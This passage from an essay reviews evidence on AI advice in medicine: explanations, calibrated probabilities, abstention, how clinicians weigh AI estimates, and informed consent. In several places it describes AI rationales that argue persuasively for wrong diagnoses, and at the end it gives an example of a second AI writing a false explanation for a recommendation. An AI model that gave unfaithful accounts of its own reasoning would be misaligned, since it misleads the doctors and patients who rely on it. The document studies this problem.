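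The evidence on catching errors is also limited. The 30.4% figure comes from 92 decisions on only four cases, the ones where GPT-4's reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis.

### Good reasons for wrong advice

The reasoning was incorrect in all four of those cases, so the experiment could not test how doctors respond to good reasons for a bad conclusion. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fool Me Once?* with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. It gave no explanation for 20 of the X-rays, a heat map for 20, a written explanation for 20 and both for 20.

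Three experienced radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was. Kayser and colleagues stress that factual correctness is different from faithfulness, which they did not test. An explanation can describe a cloudy patch accurately and still attribute it to the wrong disease.

When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with written explanations than with heat maps. They were also 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with one of the more factually correct written explanations than when it came with no explanation.

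Poor explanations improved participants' judgment in some cases and worsened it in others. When the AI wrongly suggested that part of a lung had collapsed, for example, its poor explanations helped participants notice the error. But when it correctly suggested that a patient had inhaled food or fluid, poor explanations led some participants to doubt it. Across all the cases, these effects cancelled out, and no type of explanation made a significant difference to accuracy.

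Participants nevertheless liked the written explanations best. They also thought the AI with heat maps was about 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the researchers had made all versions equally accurate.

### Why the results differ

Rationales help a doctor catch the AI's errors only if she finds fault with them more often when the advice is wrong than when it is right.

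Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A doctor notices a flaw in half of the rationales for wrong advice and a tenth of those for right advice, so she finds flaws in the rationales for 10 wrong recommendations and 8 right ones. Finding a flaw is a useful warning, because the advice is wrong in 10 of 18 cases (56%) when she finds one and in 10 of 82 (12%) when she doesn't.

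Now suppose the AI writes equally well in support of any diagnosis, so she notices a flaw in a tenth of the rationales whether the recommendation is right or wrong. She will find flaws in 2 of the wrong recommendations and 8 of the right ones. The chance that the advice is wrong is 20% whether or not she finds a flaw, so checking the rationale doesn't help her judge the advice. If she trusts the advice more because it came with reasons, she is worse off than without them.

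Language models make the second situation more likely because they can produce an argument for almost anything, as GPT-4V did when the researchers gave it wrong diagnoses. A written explanation also interprets the image, whereas someone reading a heat map has to work out why the coloured area matters. Kayser and colleagues got their best results by combining text with heat maps when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, perhaps because people could compare the text with the area the heat map highlighted.

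Expertise helps people see flaws in a rationale. A dermatologist knows that a lopsided mole can be harmless, so she can accept what GPT-4V wrote about the shape and still reject the diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified images of moles and melanomas, first with an AI's diagnosis alone and then with explanations added. The explanations named features that dermatologists use and showed where those features appeared. Accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

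That gain is less than half an image per dermatologist, and 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations. The dermatologists saw the explanations on their second look at the same images, so some may have improved just from looking twice. Even so, the result fits the idea that experts can use explanations that refer to things they know how to check.

Even an expert needs something to check the rationale against. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment had the scan and no time limit, and they rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. The primary care doctors had only a photograph, and could not feel the rash or ask when it had started. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its advice becomes harder to verify, and that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias.

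An explanation can also help only if doctors pay attention to it, and they may not do so when the recommendation is unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (2024), Nagendran and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 intensive care doctors as they made prescribing decisions in a simulated ward. The doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look noticeably longer at the explanations for the unsafe ones. They seem to have noticed the problem from the recommendation itself. In an earlier experiment by the same group with 86 intensive care doctors, suggested doses changed what the doctors prescribed, but adding a simple explanation did not increase the effect.

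An older trial suggests that even an obviously bad reason can go unnoticed. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when clinicians saw them alone, and by 9.1 points when they also saw heat maps that could have exposed the bias. The difference was not statistically significant.

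The heat maps in that trial were closer to a faithful rationale than anything GPT-4V wrote about the moles, but most clinicians did not benefit from them. Perhaps they didn't know how to read a heat map, or assumed the AI had detected something they had missed. Telling them plainly that the model had relied on the patient's age might have worked better. The trial is therefore evidence against using heat maps to expose a model's bad reasons, and weaker evidence against faithful rationales in general.

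### Replacing good explanations with faulty ones

One way to test whether an explanation's content matters is to change it while keeping the AI's advice the same. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, using a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases without AI, then with the recommended dose, and then with the dose and an explanation. The explanation listed factors, such as recent blood glucose readings, that had supposedly raised or lowered the dose.

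The clinicians' doses differed from those three specialists had agreed on by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's recommended dose, and 0.89 with both the recommendation and an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The clinicians' average confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 without AI to 7.79 with the recommendation and 8.49 with the explanation as well.

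For another ten cases, the researchers shuffled the factors and their supposed effects at random. Specialists checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to make medical sense, and nobody told the clinicians that the explanations were faulty. The benefit of the explanations shrank or even reversed, most of all for junior clinicians, who had also gained the most from the good explanations.

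This shows that people respond to an explanation's content, not just its presence. However, the researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence. A clinician who kept the right dose but felt less sure of it after reading a nonsensical explanation would have scored lower, even though losing some confidence would be sensible.

The comparison also wasn't between faithful and unfaithful explanations, because the researchers had adjusted the good ones to agree with medical knowledge. Their method fits a simple formula to the insulin model's behaviour by making this total as small as possible:

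total = mismatch with the model + *λ* × conflict with medical knowledge

If *λ* is zero, the formula follows the model as closely as it can. A larger *λ* produces explanations that doctors find more sensible but that may describe the model less accurately. The model and its recommended doses stay the same.

One patient's doctors had cut the insulin dose before lunch from 6 units to 3, and blood glucose after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation showed this combination as a reason to give less insulin, which makes no sense. After the adjustment, the explanation showed it as a reason to give more. If the original explanation misrepresented the insulin model, the adjustment corrected the error. But if the model did treat the combination as a reason to give less, the adjustment hid a fault that a doctor would want to know about.

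He and colleagues report that the overlap between the explanation's ten most important factors and those chosen by specialists rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. This measures the explanation's agreement with doctors, which would also rise if the method had learned to hide the model's mistakes.

### The missing trial

None of these experiments compares a faithful rationale with an equally persuasive unfaithful one. Xu, Hu and colleagues compared unfaithful text with a prediction alone. Spitzer and colleagues compared formats without testing whether GPT-4's reasoning was faithful, and He and colleagues compared sensible explanations with nonsense. If a future study found that doctors did better with a faithful rationale, we would want to know that this was because it was faithful, not because it was clearer or more detailed.

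Such a trial could use the case of the woman with sepsis whose beta-blocker slowed her heart. Researchers could start with a model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor, like the one that predicted deaths from pneumonia, so they know exactly what drove each estimate. If the model rated her risk of sepsis as low mainly because her heart rate was 88, a faithful rationale would give that as the main reason, while an unfaithful one might give her normal blood pressure and temperature instead. Both would cite true facts about her, in the same number of words and the same tone.

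The researchers would then ask a separate group of clinicians to rate how convincing each rationale was, and keep only the pairs with equal ratings. These clinicians should not see the rest of the patient's record. A normal heart rate sounds reassuring to someone who doesn't know about the beta-blocker. If the raters did know, they would rate the faithful rationale as less convincing, and the researchers would discard the cases in which a faithful rationale could help.

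Clinicians in the main trial would see the whole record, including the medicine list. For each patient, the trial would randomly assign a clinician to see the faithful rationale, the unfaithful one or only the estimate. Some of the AI's estimates would be right. Some would be wrong because the model had relied on something a doctor could recognise as misleading, such as the heart rate of a patient on a beta-blocker. Others would be wrong for reasons no rationale could reveal, such as an infection too recent to have changed any of the measurements.

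If faithfulness helps, clinicians who see the faithful rationale should reject more of the estimates that rest on a misleading factor, but do no better on the infections that nobody could have detected. The researchers would also need to check that these clinicians don't reject more of the correct estimates. If they asked clinicians for a probability as well as a decision, they could see whether a faithful rationale also helps prevent double counting, as with the man's swollen calf.

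The trial would probably not need many more clinicians than the 101 radiologists Spitzer and colleagues recruited. Suppose clinicians follow 30% of the misleading estimates when the rationale is unfaithful and 20% when it is faithful. The researchers would need about 290 decisions with each kind of rationale to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. If every clinician made three such decisions with each kind, that would take about 100 clinicians, and probably somewhat more because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

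If the faithful rationale made no difference even in the beta-blocker cases, there would be little reason to show doctors one to help them catch errors. If it did help, hospitals would still need to know how many of the AI's real mistakes come from a factor that a doctor could recognise as misleading. For a language model, they would also need a way to obtain a faithful rationale.

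## Do clinicians act well on calibrated probabilities?

If rationales do little to help doctors catch errors, a hospital might show them only a probability. The argument from treatment thresholds implies that this is enough if the number is right and the doctor acts on it. Suppose software gives the man with the swollen calf a 31% chance of a clot. His doctor could still make the wrong decision, either because only 10% of patients with that estimate have a clot, or because 31% is accurate but the doctor doesn't use it properly.

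### Stated confidence and accuracy

The easiest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties. Each model rated its certainty in each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

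Suppose a model gives 80 answers with 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 20 answers with 70% confidence, of which 55% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 15 points, so the expected calibration error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 points.

The calibration error was 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.3 for GPT-5 and 12.7 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only the fifth best calibrated. Averaged over the models, the error ranged from 4.1 points for questions about skin to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. Some of that spread may be chance, since each model answered only 100 questions per specialty. Still, a doctor who has learned to trust a model's "90%" in one specialty shouldn't assume it is as reliable in another.

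Confidence ratings that are the same for every answer don't show a doctor which answers to check, even if their calibration error is low. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026), three cheaper models diagnosed 78 skin conditions from patients' own photographs, with confidence ratings that were too high and hardly varied with the difficulty of the case. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models rated their leading diagnosis 4 or 5 out of 5 in more than 95% of conversations.

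Researchers can sometimes get a better confidence estimate from inside the model than from the confidence it states. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, including the letter of each answer option. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) reports that these probabilities predicted right answers better than stated confidence did in every model tested, though the difference was tiny for GPT-4o. Training can also improve stated confidence, but *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports that two small models for medical images still couldn't separate their right answers from their wrong ones on questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

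### Models that give only probabilities

Some newer systems, known as decision models, take a case and a list of permitted answers and return a probability for each answer, with no rationale. People who think a calibrated output is enough have been asking for something close to this. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models in October 2026 on 172 questions from Spanish medical exams and 52 written cases. Most of the cases were published reports of rare diseases, and each had up to 18 candidate diagnoses. The table gives the results for one model, Jev.

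| | Exam questions in Spanish | Written cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 160 of 172 (93.0%) | 26 of 52 (50.0%) |
| Average probability given to the chosen answer | 91.5% | 65.9% |
| Answers with a probability of 90% or more | 130 | 13 |
| Right answers among these | 128 (98.5%) | 11 (84.6%) |

Jev was well calibrated on the exam and overconfident on the cases, which are closer to what a rheumatologist faces. Thirteen answers are too few to measure its reliability at high probabilities, but the 16-point gap between its average probability and its accuracy over all 52 cases is stronger evidence of overconfidence. A hospital that had validated Jev only on exam questions would have put too much trust in its probabilities for cases like these.

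Two models can also give the same probability and deserve different amounts of trust. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), a model called Jev gave 877 answers a probability of at least 90%. These probabilities averaged 98.2%, and 98.3% of the answers were right. Another model, Solar Decide, gave 1,017 answers an average probability of 97.9%, but only 89.2% were right. It made 110 mistakes in those answers, compared with the roughly 21 expected if its probabilities had been accurate.

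### Recalibration

Conventional risk models have an advantage here, because developers can calibrate their probabilities against patients' outcomes before release, but the models can still lose calibration afterwards. If doctors start scanning people they would once have sent home, clots become rarer among the patients scanned, and a model built on the old patients will overestimate the risk. A disease and its treatment can also change, as they did after hospitals adopted Epic's model in the pandemic.

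The simplest repair is to multiply every patient's odds by the same number, chosen so that the average prediction matches the share of recent patients who had the disease. Suppose this number is 4/9. An estimate of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, which become 1 to 9, or 10%. An estimate of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, which become 4 to 9, or about 31%.

With a treatment threshold of 20%, recalibration changes the decision for everyone whose original estimate was between 20% and 36%. Doctors had been giving these patients an anticoagulant that was likely to do more harm than good. Monitoring the AUC would not have revealed the problem, because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, and recalibration leaves the ranking unchanged. If the model exaggerates high risks more than low ones, the hospital can also raise the odds to a power between 0 and 1, which pulls extreme estimates towards the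 middle.

Recalibration uses recent patient outcomes, and a useful model changes those outcomes. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40% of a group of patients will get worse without extra care, and the extra care prevents half of those cases. Only 20% get worse, so the model appears to overestimate risk. If the hospital recalibrates it on these patients, its risk estimates will fall, and doctors may withdraw the care that was working.

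The same recalibration can correct a language model's stated confidence, but only on the kind of task that supplied the data. Recalibrating Jev's probabilities on exam questions would have changed almost nothing, because they were already accurate there. Recalibration also can't make ratings distinguish between patients if every patient gets the same one.

### Declining uncertain cases

A system can also use an imperfect probability to abstain, leaving uncertain cases to a person. Madrid-García and colleagues tried a rule that keeps answers with a probability of at least 90% and defers the rest. On the Spanish exam questions, Jev would have kept 130 answers and deferred 42, of which 32 were right. A doctor would therefore have reviewed about a quarter of the answers and had the chance to catch 10 of the 12 errors.

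On the written cases, the same rule would have deferred 39 of 52 answers and kept 13, two of which were wrong. GPT-6 Luna, a language model the researchers used as a decision model, kept 22 answers, one of which was wrong. A higher cut-off would usually leave fewer errors among the kept answers, but doctors would have to review more correct answers.

Models often fail to abstain when none of the other answers is right. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, first gave models 500 ordinary exam questions. GPT-5 answered 82.8% correctly with an average confidence of 80.9%, and GPT-4o answered 78.4% correctly with an average confidence of 90.9%. The researchers then replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, and GPT-4o 38%.

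GPT-5 looks worse on this test, but its average confidence fell to 69%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 86%. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with high confidence in 19% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-4o, so a rule based on confidence would have stopped more of GPT-5's errors. The wording of the new option may also have made models less likely to choose it. The questions still contained enough information to answer them, but the correct answer was missing from the options, so "none of the above" would have been a fairer option.

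A 90% cut-off can also be the wrong rule for a treatment decision. If the man has a 60% chance of a clot, a system that requires 90% confidence in a diagnosis will decline his case. But if the treatment threshold is 20%, a calibrated 60% is more than enough to justify the anticoagulant. Software that advises on treatment should decline a case when it can't tell which side of the threshold the patient is on. This may happen when the estimated probability is near 20%, but seldom when it is 60%.

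### How radiologists used an AI's probabilities

Even a good probability helps only if the doctor combines it correctly with what she already knows. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 patients. The radiologists gave a probability for each finding, sometimes after seeing an AI's probabilities. Because many of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

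The AI alone ranked patients better than 78% of the radiologists did. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they did no better. They did better when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and worse when the AI was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a formula for how the radiologists revised their estimates:

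new odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI evidence)^0.26

"AI evidence" is the number by which the AI's estimate should multiply the odds. Someone who combined the two perfectly would have 1 for both exponents. The exponent of 0.26 means the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of disease, and the AI's estimate should multiply the odds by 8. The odds should rise from 1 to 4 to 8 to 4, a probability of 67%. According to the formula, she will say about 34%. Some of this caution may have been reasonable, because an AUC doesn't show that an AI's probabilities are calibrated.

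Underweighting the AI's estimate can't by itself explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists less accurate, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. The best-fitting formula also included double counting, meaning that radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent of what they had seen in the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 40% chance that this patient has it. The AI analyses the same shadow and estimates 30%. If 30% of patients with this pair of estimates really have the finding, she should lower her estimate to 30%. But the AI's estimate is three times the usual rate, so it seems to support the finding if she treats it as separate evidence. It raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of about 3.9. Even with the low weight of 0.26, the formula raises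 her estimate from 40% to about 50%.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the AI as independent of their own judgment pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. A heat map could have shown a radiologist that the AI had responded to the same shadow they had, but not how much weight to still give its estimate.

The paper proposes dividing the work between software and radiologists. Software would decide the cases where the AI is confident and abstain from the rest, and radiologists would read most of those without seeing the AI's estimate. The calculation behind this proposal assumes that the five experts' opinion is the right standard and considers one finding at a time, so it is weak evidence for letting software read X-rays alone. It is stronger evidence that showing every doctor every probability may be harmful.

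Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same experiment across 15 findings, where AI raised average accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose own confidence better matched their accuracy tended to gain more from AI. The association was modest and was no longer statistically significant when Martin used a more detailed measure of calibration. Teaching doctors how often they are right might help them use AI, but this analysis can't show that it would.

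Doctors may also change how they use software as they get to know it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that looks for clots in the lung. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Patient deaths did not change, which is reassuring but doesn't show which explanation is right. Rejection rates also varied between radiologists, from almost none of the flagged clots to half of them.

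### Before or after the doctor decides

One way to protect a doctor's judgment is to ask for her diagnosis before showing her the AI's. In the dermatology experiment, Xu, Hu and colleagues randomly assigned people to two groups. One group made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided again. The other saw the AI's answer from the start, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the answer hidden.

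Whether people saw the AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis made little difference to final accuracy, about half a point among laypeople and two points among primary care doctors. Both differences could be due to chance, and the result for doctors is too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points. More people missed all the cases the AI got wrong when they saw its answer first, so Xu, Hu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. But missing all those cases is a weak measure of deference for doctors who were rarely right to begin with, and the increase among laypeople was not statistically significant.

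Asking the doctor for her own probability first also lets software combine it with the AI's and allow for the overlap, so she doesn't have to do the calculation in her head. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the best combination of the two had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. Doctors might learn to exaggerate their estimates to sway the result, which Agarwal and colleagues mention but did not test.

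### Warnings and traffic lights

A hospital could also warn people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same mixture of cells. Students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong had an error rate of 13% on those ten samples, compared with 20% for students who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who had read neither statement.

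The difference between the two wordings could be chance, but students who were warned about errors did significantly better in the second half of the task than those who were not. The warning did not noticeably harm their performance when the AI was right. But in a later experiment, people who had both a warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

The uninformed students later gave the most accurate estimate of how often the AI had been wrong, yet they had followed its bad advice most often. People can know an overall error rate without knowing which advice to reject. The participants were students doing an easy task, and doctors with a patient's record may respond differently.

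A randomised trial from June 2026 tested a more specific signal on 72 physicians who used advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Some saw only the advice, while others also saw a cue about the model's accuracy and a traffic light for each case. The cues raised scores by 7.6 points, which is encouraging because neither requires a doctor to judge a persuasive rationale.

But the traffic light was not a calibrated probability. Its colour came from averaging three models' ratings, and models can agree because they make the same mistake. To calibrate it, researchers would have to collect many pieces of advice for each colour and count how many were right. If, for example, 95% of green-light advice and 60% of red-light advice turned out to be right, a hospital could display those percentages instead of the colours.

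Physicians who saw the light also saw the accuracy cue, so it's unclear how much of the 7.6 points came from each. The light may have helped them spot the bad advice, or the cues may just have made them more careful with every case. Researchers could test this by giving another group the same accuracy cue with randomly coloured lights. If that group did just as well, the benefit would not have come from the light's information about individual cases.

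## What patients must be told for informed consent

Once a doctor has decided what to recommend, she needs her patient's consent. She should tell the woman with chest pain what a CT scan could find, what harm it could do and what might happen without it. It is less clear whether she must also say that software recommended the scan, and why.

### The legal standards

Courts have disagreed about what a doctor must disclose. In *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), the Kansas Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in similar circumstances. *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) concerned a young man whose surgeon had not warned him that a back operation could paralyse him. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. *Informed Consent and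 Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) reports that American states are about evenly divided between the two standards. Some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a patient-based standard in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and her obstetrician did not tell her that diabetic women face a 9–10% risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck during a vaginal birth. This happened to her son, who was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives, which in her case included a caesarean. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

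These standards concern the treatment, not how the doctor came to recommend it. To win a claim in the United States, a patient generally has to show that the doctor failed to disclose a risk, that the risk came true, and that disclosure would have led to a different choice.

The reasons for the woman's scan, such as her recent surgery, may not be what caused the software to recommend it. Consent law clearly covers the reasons, at least as far as they concern risks, benefits and alternatives, but people disagree about whether it also covers what caused the recommendation.

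### Why consent may not require the software's reasons

Cohen points out that a doctor's recommendation may draw on half-remembered lectures, habits picked up from colleagues, journal articles and the last 30 patients she saw. No court expects her to list all this, and most patients would find it odd if she did. If software is just one more influence on her thinking, she doesn't have to mention it either.

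A patient would want to know if her doctor had consulted a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. Cohen asks whether opaque software is more like the toy or like aspirin. For decades doctors couldn't explain how aspirin worked, but they had good evidence that it did. This suggests that doctors should have to disclose their use of software only when nobody has good evidence that it is reliable. Cohen doubts that consent law is the best way to deal with such software, since regulators could demand the evidence directly.

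Other comparisons favour disclosure. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a patient said he had asked for a particular urologist, but two of the urologist's colleagues operated instead. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that he could sue. A doctor who simply passes on the software's recommendations is arguably making a similar substitution. In *Moore v. Regents* (1990), a doctor had not told his patient that he planned to develop a cell line from the patient's spleen. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal interests that may affect their judgment. By analogy, a patient might have a right to know that a hospital had chosen its software to cut costs.

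Cohen concludes that doctors can usually leave AI unmentioned without breaching American consent law. A patient's claim is more plausible if the software is especially opaque, largely determines the decision or serves some goal other than the patient's health, or if the doctor lies about using it when asked. Cohen and Slottje still find the law uncertain in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent* (2024), and propose an approach based on shared decision-making.

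Blackman and Veerapen compare opaque software with diagnoses of idiopathic disease, where the cause is unknown, and diagnoses of exclusion, which doctors reach by ruling out the alternatives, without a confirming test. Patients consent to treatment after both kinds of diagnosis, and Blackman and Veerapen found no literature that regards this as a problem for consent. They suspect that critics of opaque AI are applying a double standard.

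The comparison shows that patients can consent without knowing what caused their disease. It is a weaker defence of opaque advice, because a doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can say which diseases she ruled out and how, and her patient can ask about one she missed. If an opaque model supplies the diagnosis, the patient has no such reasoning to question unless the doctor has done her own.

Blackman and Veerapen also pose a dilemma about treatment recommendations. If the doctor has other knowledge to judge the recommendation by, she can give the patient her own reasons. If she has none, she couldn't assess the software's explanation anyway, so she has to rely on the software's track record. But they overlook that a patient with no medical knowledge can still notice when a system gives great weight to something she doesn't care about.

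### Why this treatment for this patient

Chan thinks patients need more than a list of risks. If a doctor can only pass on a ranking of treatments and their chances of success, she can look up the side effects of each, but she can't explain why some treatments are on the list and others aren't. Her patient will struggle to choose between them. Chan quotes a transplant survivor who wanted a lot of information and, without it, "felt like they were deliberately hiding things from us". Chan also cites researchers who report that patients have more faith in a doctor who admits she doesn't know something and promises to find out than in one who dismisses the question. That seems to favour telling patients when software is opaque over refusing to use it.

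Giacobello (2025), in *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings*, treats explicability as a precondition of autonomy. On this view, patients need to know how AI influenced their doctor's judgment and understand the logic behind its output. But patients seldom know the logic behind a doctor's own judgment, so this standard would also cast doubt on much of the consent doctors obtain without AI.

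Muralidharan and colleagues defend a more modest requirement, that patients should be able to see why a treatment fits their values. They imagine a doctor who recommends a treatment without discussing it, saying only, "Trust me, I have known you for the past thirty years." Although he is right about what the patient would want, and the patient has good reason to believe him, he has taken over a decision that belongs to the patient.

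A model's reliability can be enough for one part of a decision and not for another. A patient can reasonably rely on a well-tested model's estimate of how long people like her survive, but she is entitled to judge for herself whether the extra time is worth how the treatment would affect her life.

### When a ranking contains a value judgment

Software can make a value judgment about treatment without anyone noticing. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, IBM's Watson for Oncology, an early system for recommending cancer treatments, ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life, not by their effect on its quality. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, warns that fixed and hidden value judgments of this kind could bring back paternalistic medicine, with a computer instead of a doctor deciding what is best for the patient.

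Suppose a 78-year-old widower with cancer cares most about continuing to live on his own. A system predicts the following for two treatments.

| | Survival | Months living independently | Months needing daily care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 30 months | 12 | 18 |
| Treatment B | 24 months | 20 | 4 |

The system ranks by survival, so it puts A first. The widower might not. Let *w* be how much a month of needing daily care is worth to him, compared with a month of independence. The value of each treatment is then:

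value = independent months + *w* × months needing care

Ranking by survival amounts to setting *w* at 1, as if the two kinds of month were equally good. The treatments are equally valuable when:

12 + 18*w* = 20 + 4*w*

This gives *w* = 8/14, or about 0.57. If he values a month of needing care at less than 0.57 of an independent month, he should choose B. At *w* = 0.25, for example, A is worth 16.5 independent months and B 21.

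Perfectly calibrated survival figures need not reveal the value of *w*. A system that set *w* at 0.7 would also rank A first (24.6 against 22.8) and could report the same 30 and 24 months. If the widower saw only the ranking and those figures, he couldn't tell that either system had assigned a value to his independence.

A persuasive rationale could make the value judgment even harder to notice. The software might write that option A is best because it controls the tumour longest and most patients of this patient's age complete it. His doctor could confirm both facts and still miss the value judgment in the word "best". A checkable argument for A would have to include that judgment as a premise, so that the patient could reject it.

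*Montgomery* already gives him some legal protection. If his doctor knows how much he values his independence, she must tell him that A threatens it and that B is a reasonable alternative, whatever the software recommends. This protects him only if she has asked what he wants and knows that the treatments differ in this way.

### Is it enough to disclose the objective?

The software could display a statement that it ranks treatments by expected survival and ignores independence. If it does calculate survival and sort the treatments by it, this statement and the full table are enough for the widower to choose. A faithful account of how his blood tests led to the prediction of 30 months would not help him weigh independence against survival, though it might help his doctor judge whether the prediction is right.

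Knowing an algorithm's objective isn't much use to a patient unless she also knows its predictions. In Muralidharan and colleagues' example, a patient hopes to live to see her granddaughter born, but an algorithm with a different objective recommends palliative care. Even if she knows that the objective differs from hers, she can't conclude that chemotherapy would suit her better. The algorithm may have predicted that chemotherapy would cause more suffering than she would accept, or that it wouldn't keep her alive long enough.

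The stated objective may also misdescribe what the system does. Developers often train a system on cases where experts have marked the correct treatment, and it may learn to agree with the experts without calculating survival. Suppose those experts tended to avoid demanding treatments for people who lived alone, because they assumed such patients couldn't cope. The system might then rank B first for the widower because of an assumption about him that he would resent, even though it was documented as ranking by survival.

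*Owning Decisions* argues that people who use AI systems that make value judgments may need both a general account of the system's values and an account of the specific value judgments behind each output. That seems right if the doctor and patient rely on the system's ranking of treatments. But they could instead ask for calibrated predictions of survival and independence under each reasonable treatment, and the patient could weigh those outcomes himself. For language models this is the safer course, because nobody has a reliable way to get a faithful account of why a model produced a particular ranking.

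A system can predict how long a patient would stay independent after each treatment only if someone has recorded how long earlier patients did, and hospitals probably have better records of when patients died. The system can leave a treatment off its list, and then nobody sees a prediction for it. The doctor therefore has to know the reasonable alternatives without the software's help.

McDougall proposes "value-flexible" AI that would respond to each patient's goals. Muralidharan and colleagues support the aim but doubt that any questionnaire short enough for patients to tolerate could cover everything that matters to them. For example, a woman might not want to live six more months in suffering, but change her mind when her daughter turns out to be pregnant.

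Cohen suggests that doctors and patients could change a system's inputs together and see how the recommendation responds. The widower could lower *w* and see B overtake A at 0.57. This would give him a faithful account of how the ranking depends on his values, and he wouldn't need to understand anything else about the software. But Cohen worries that people might trust an algorithm more just because they could adjust it.

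### A false explanation for the right treatment

Muralidharan and colleagues describe another patient, Hal, who has cancer and three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give him six more months but make him suffer a great deal. He has settled his affairs and isn't waiting for any particular event. Software recommends palliative care, largely because he plays badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in its training data. A second AI then writes that the reason for the recommendation is that chemotherapy causes tiredness, nausea, mouth sores and loss of appetite, and few people would accept these for six extra months. Hal, who loves food, agrees and declines chemotherapy, which is the right choice for him.

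Muralidharan and colleagues see nothing wrong with this. Hal has good reasons for his decision, and hearing about the badminton might have led him to reject the right treatment. They argue that withholding irrelevant and distracting information from him is not paternalistic.

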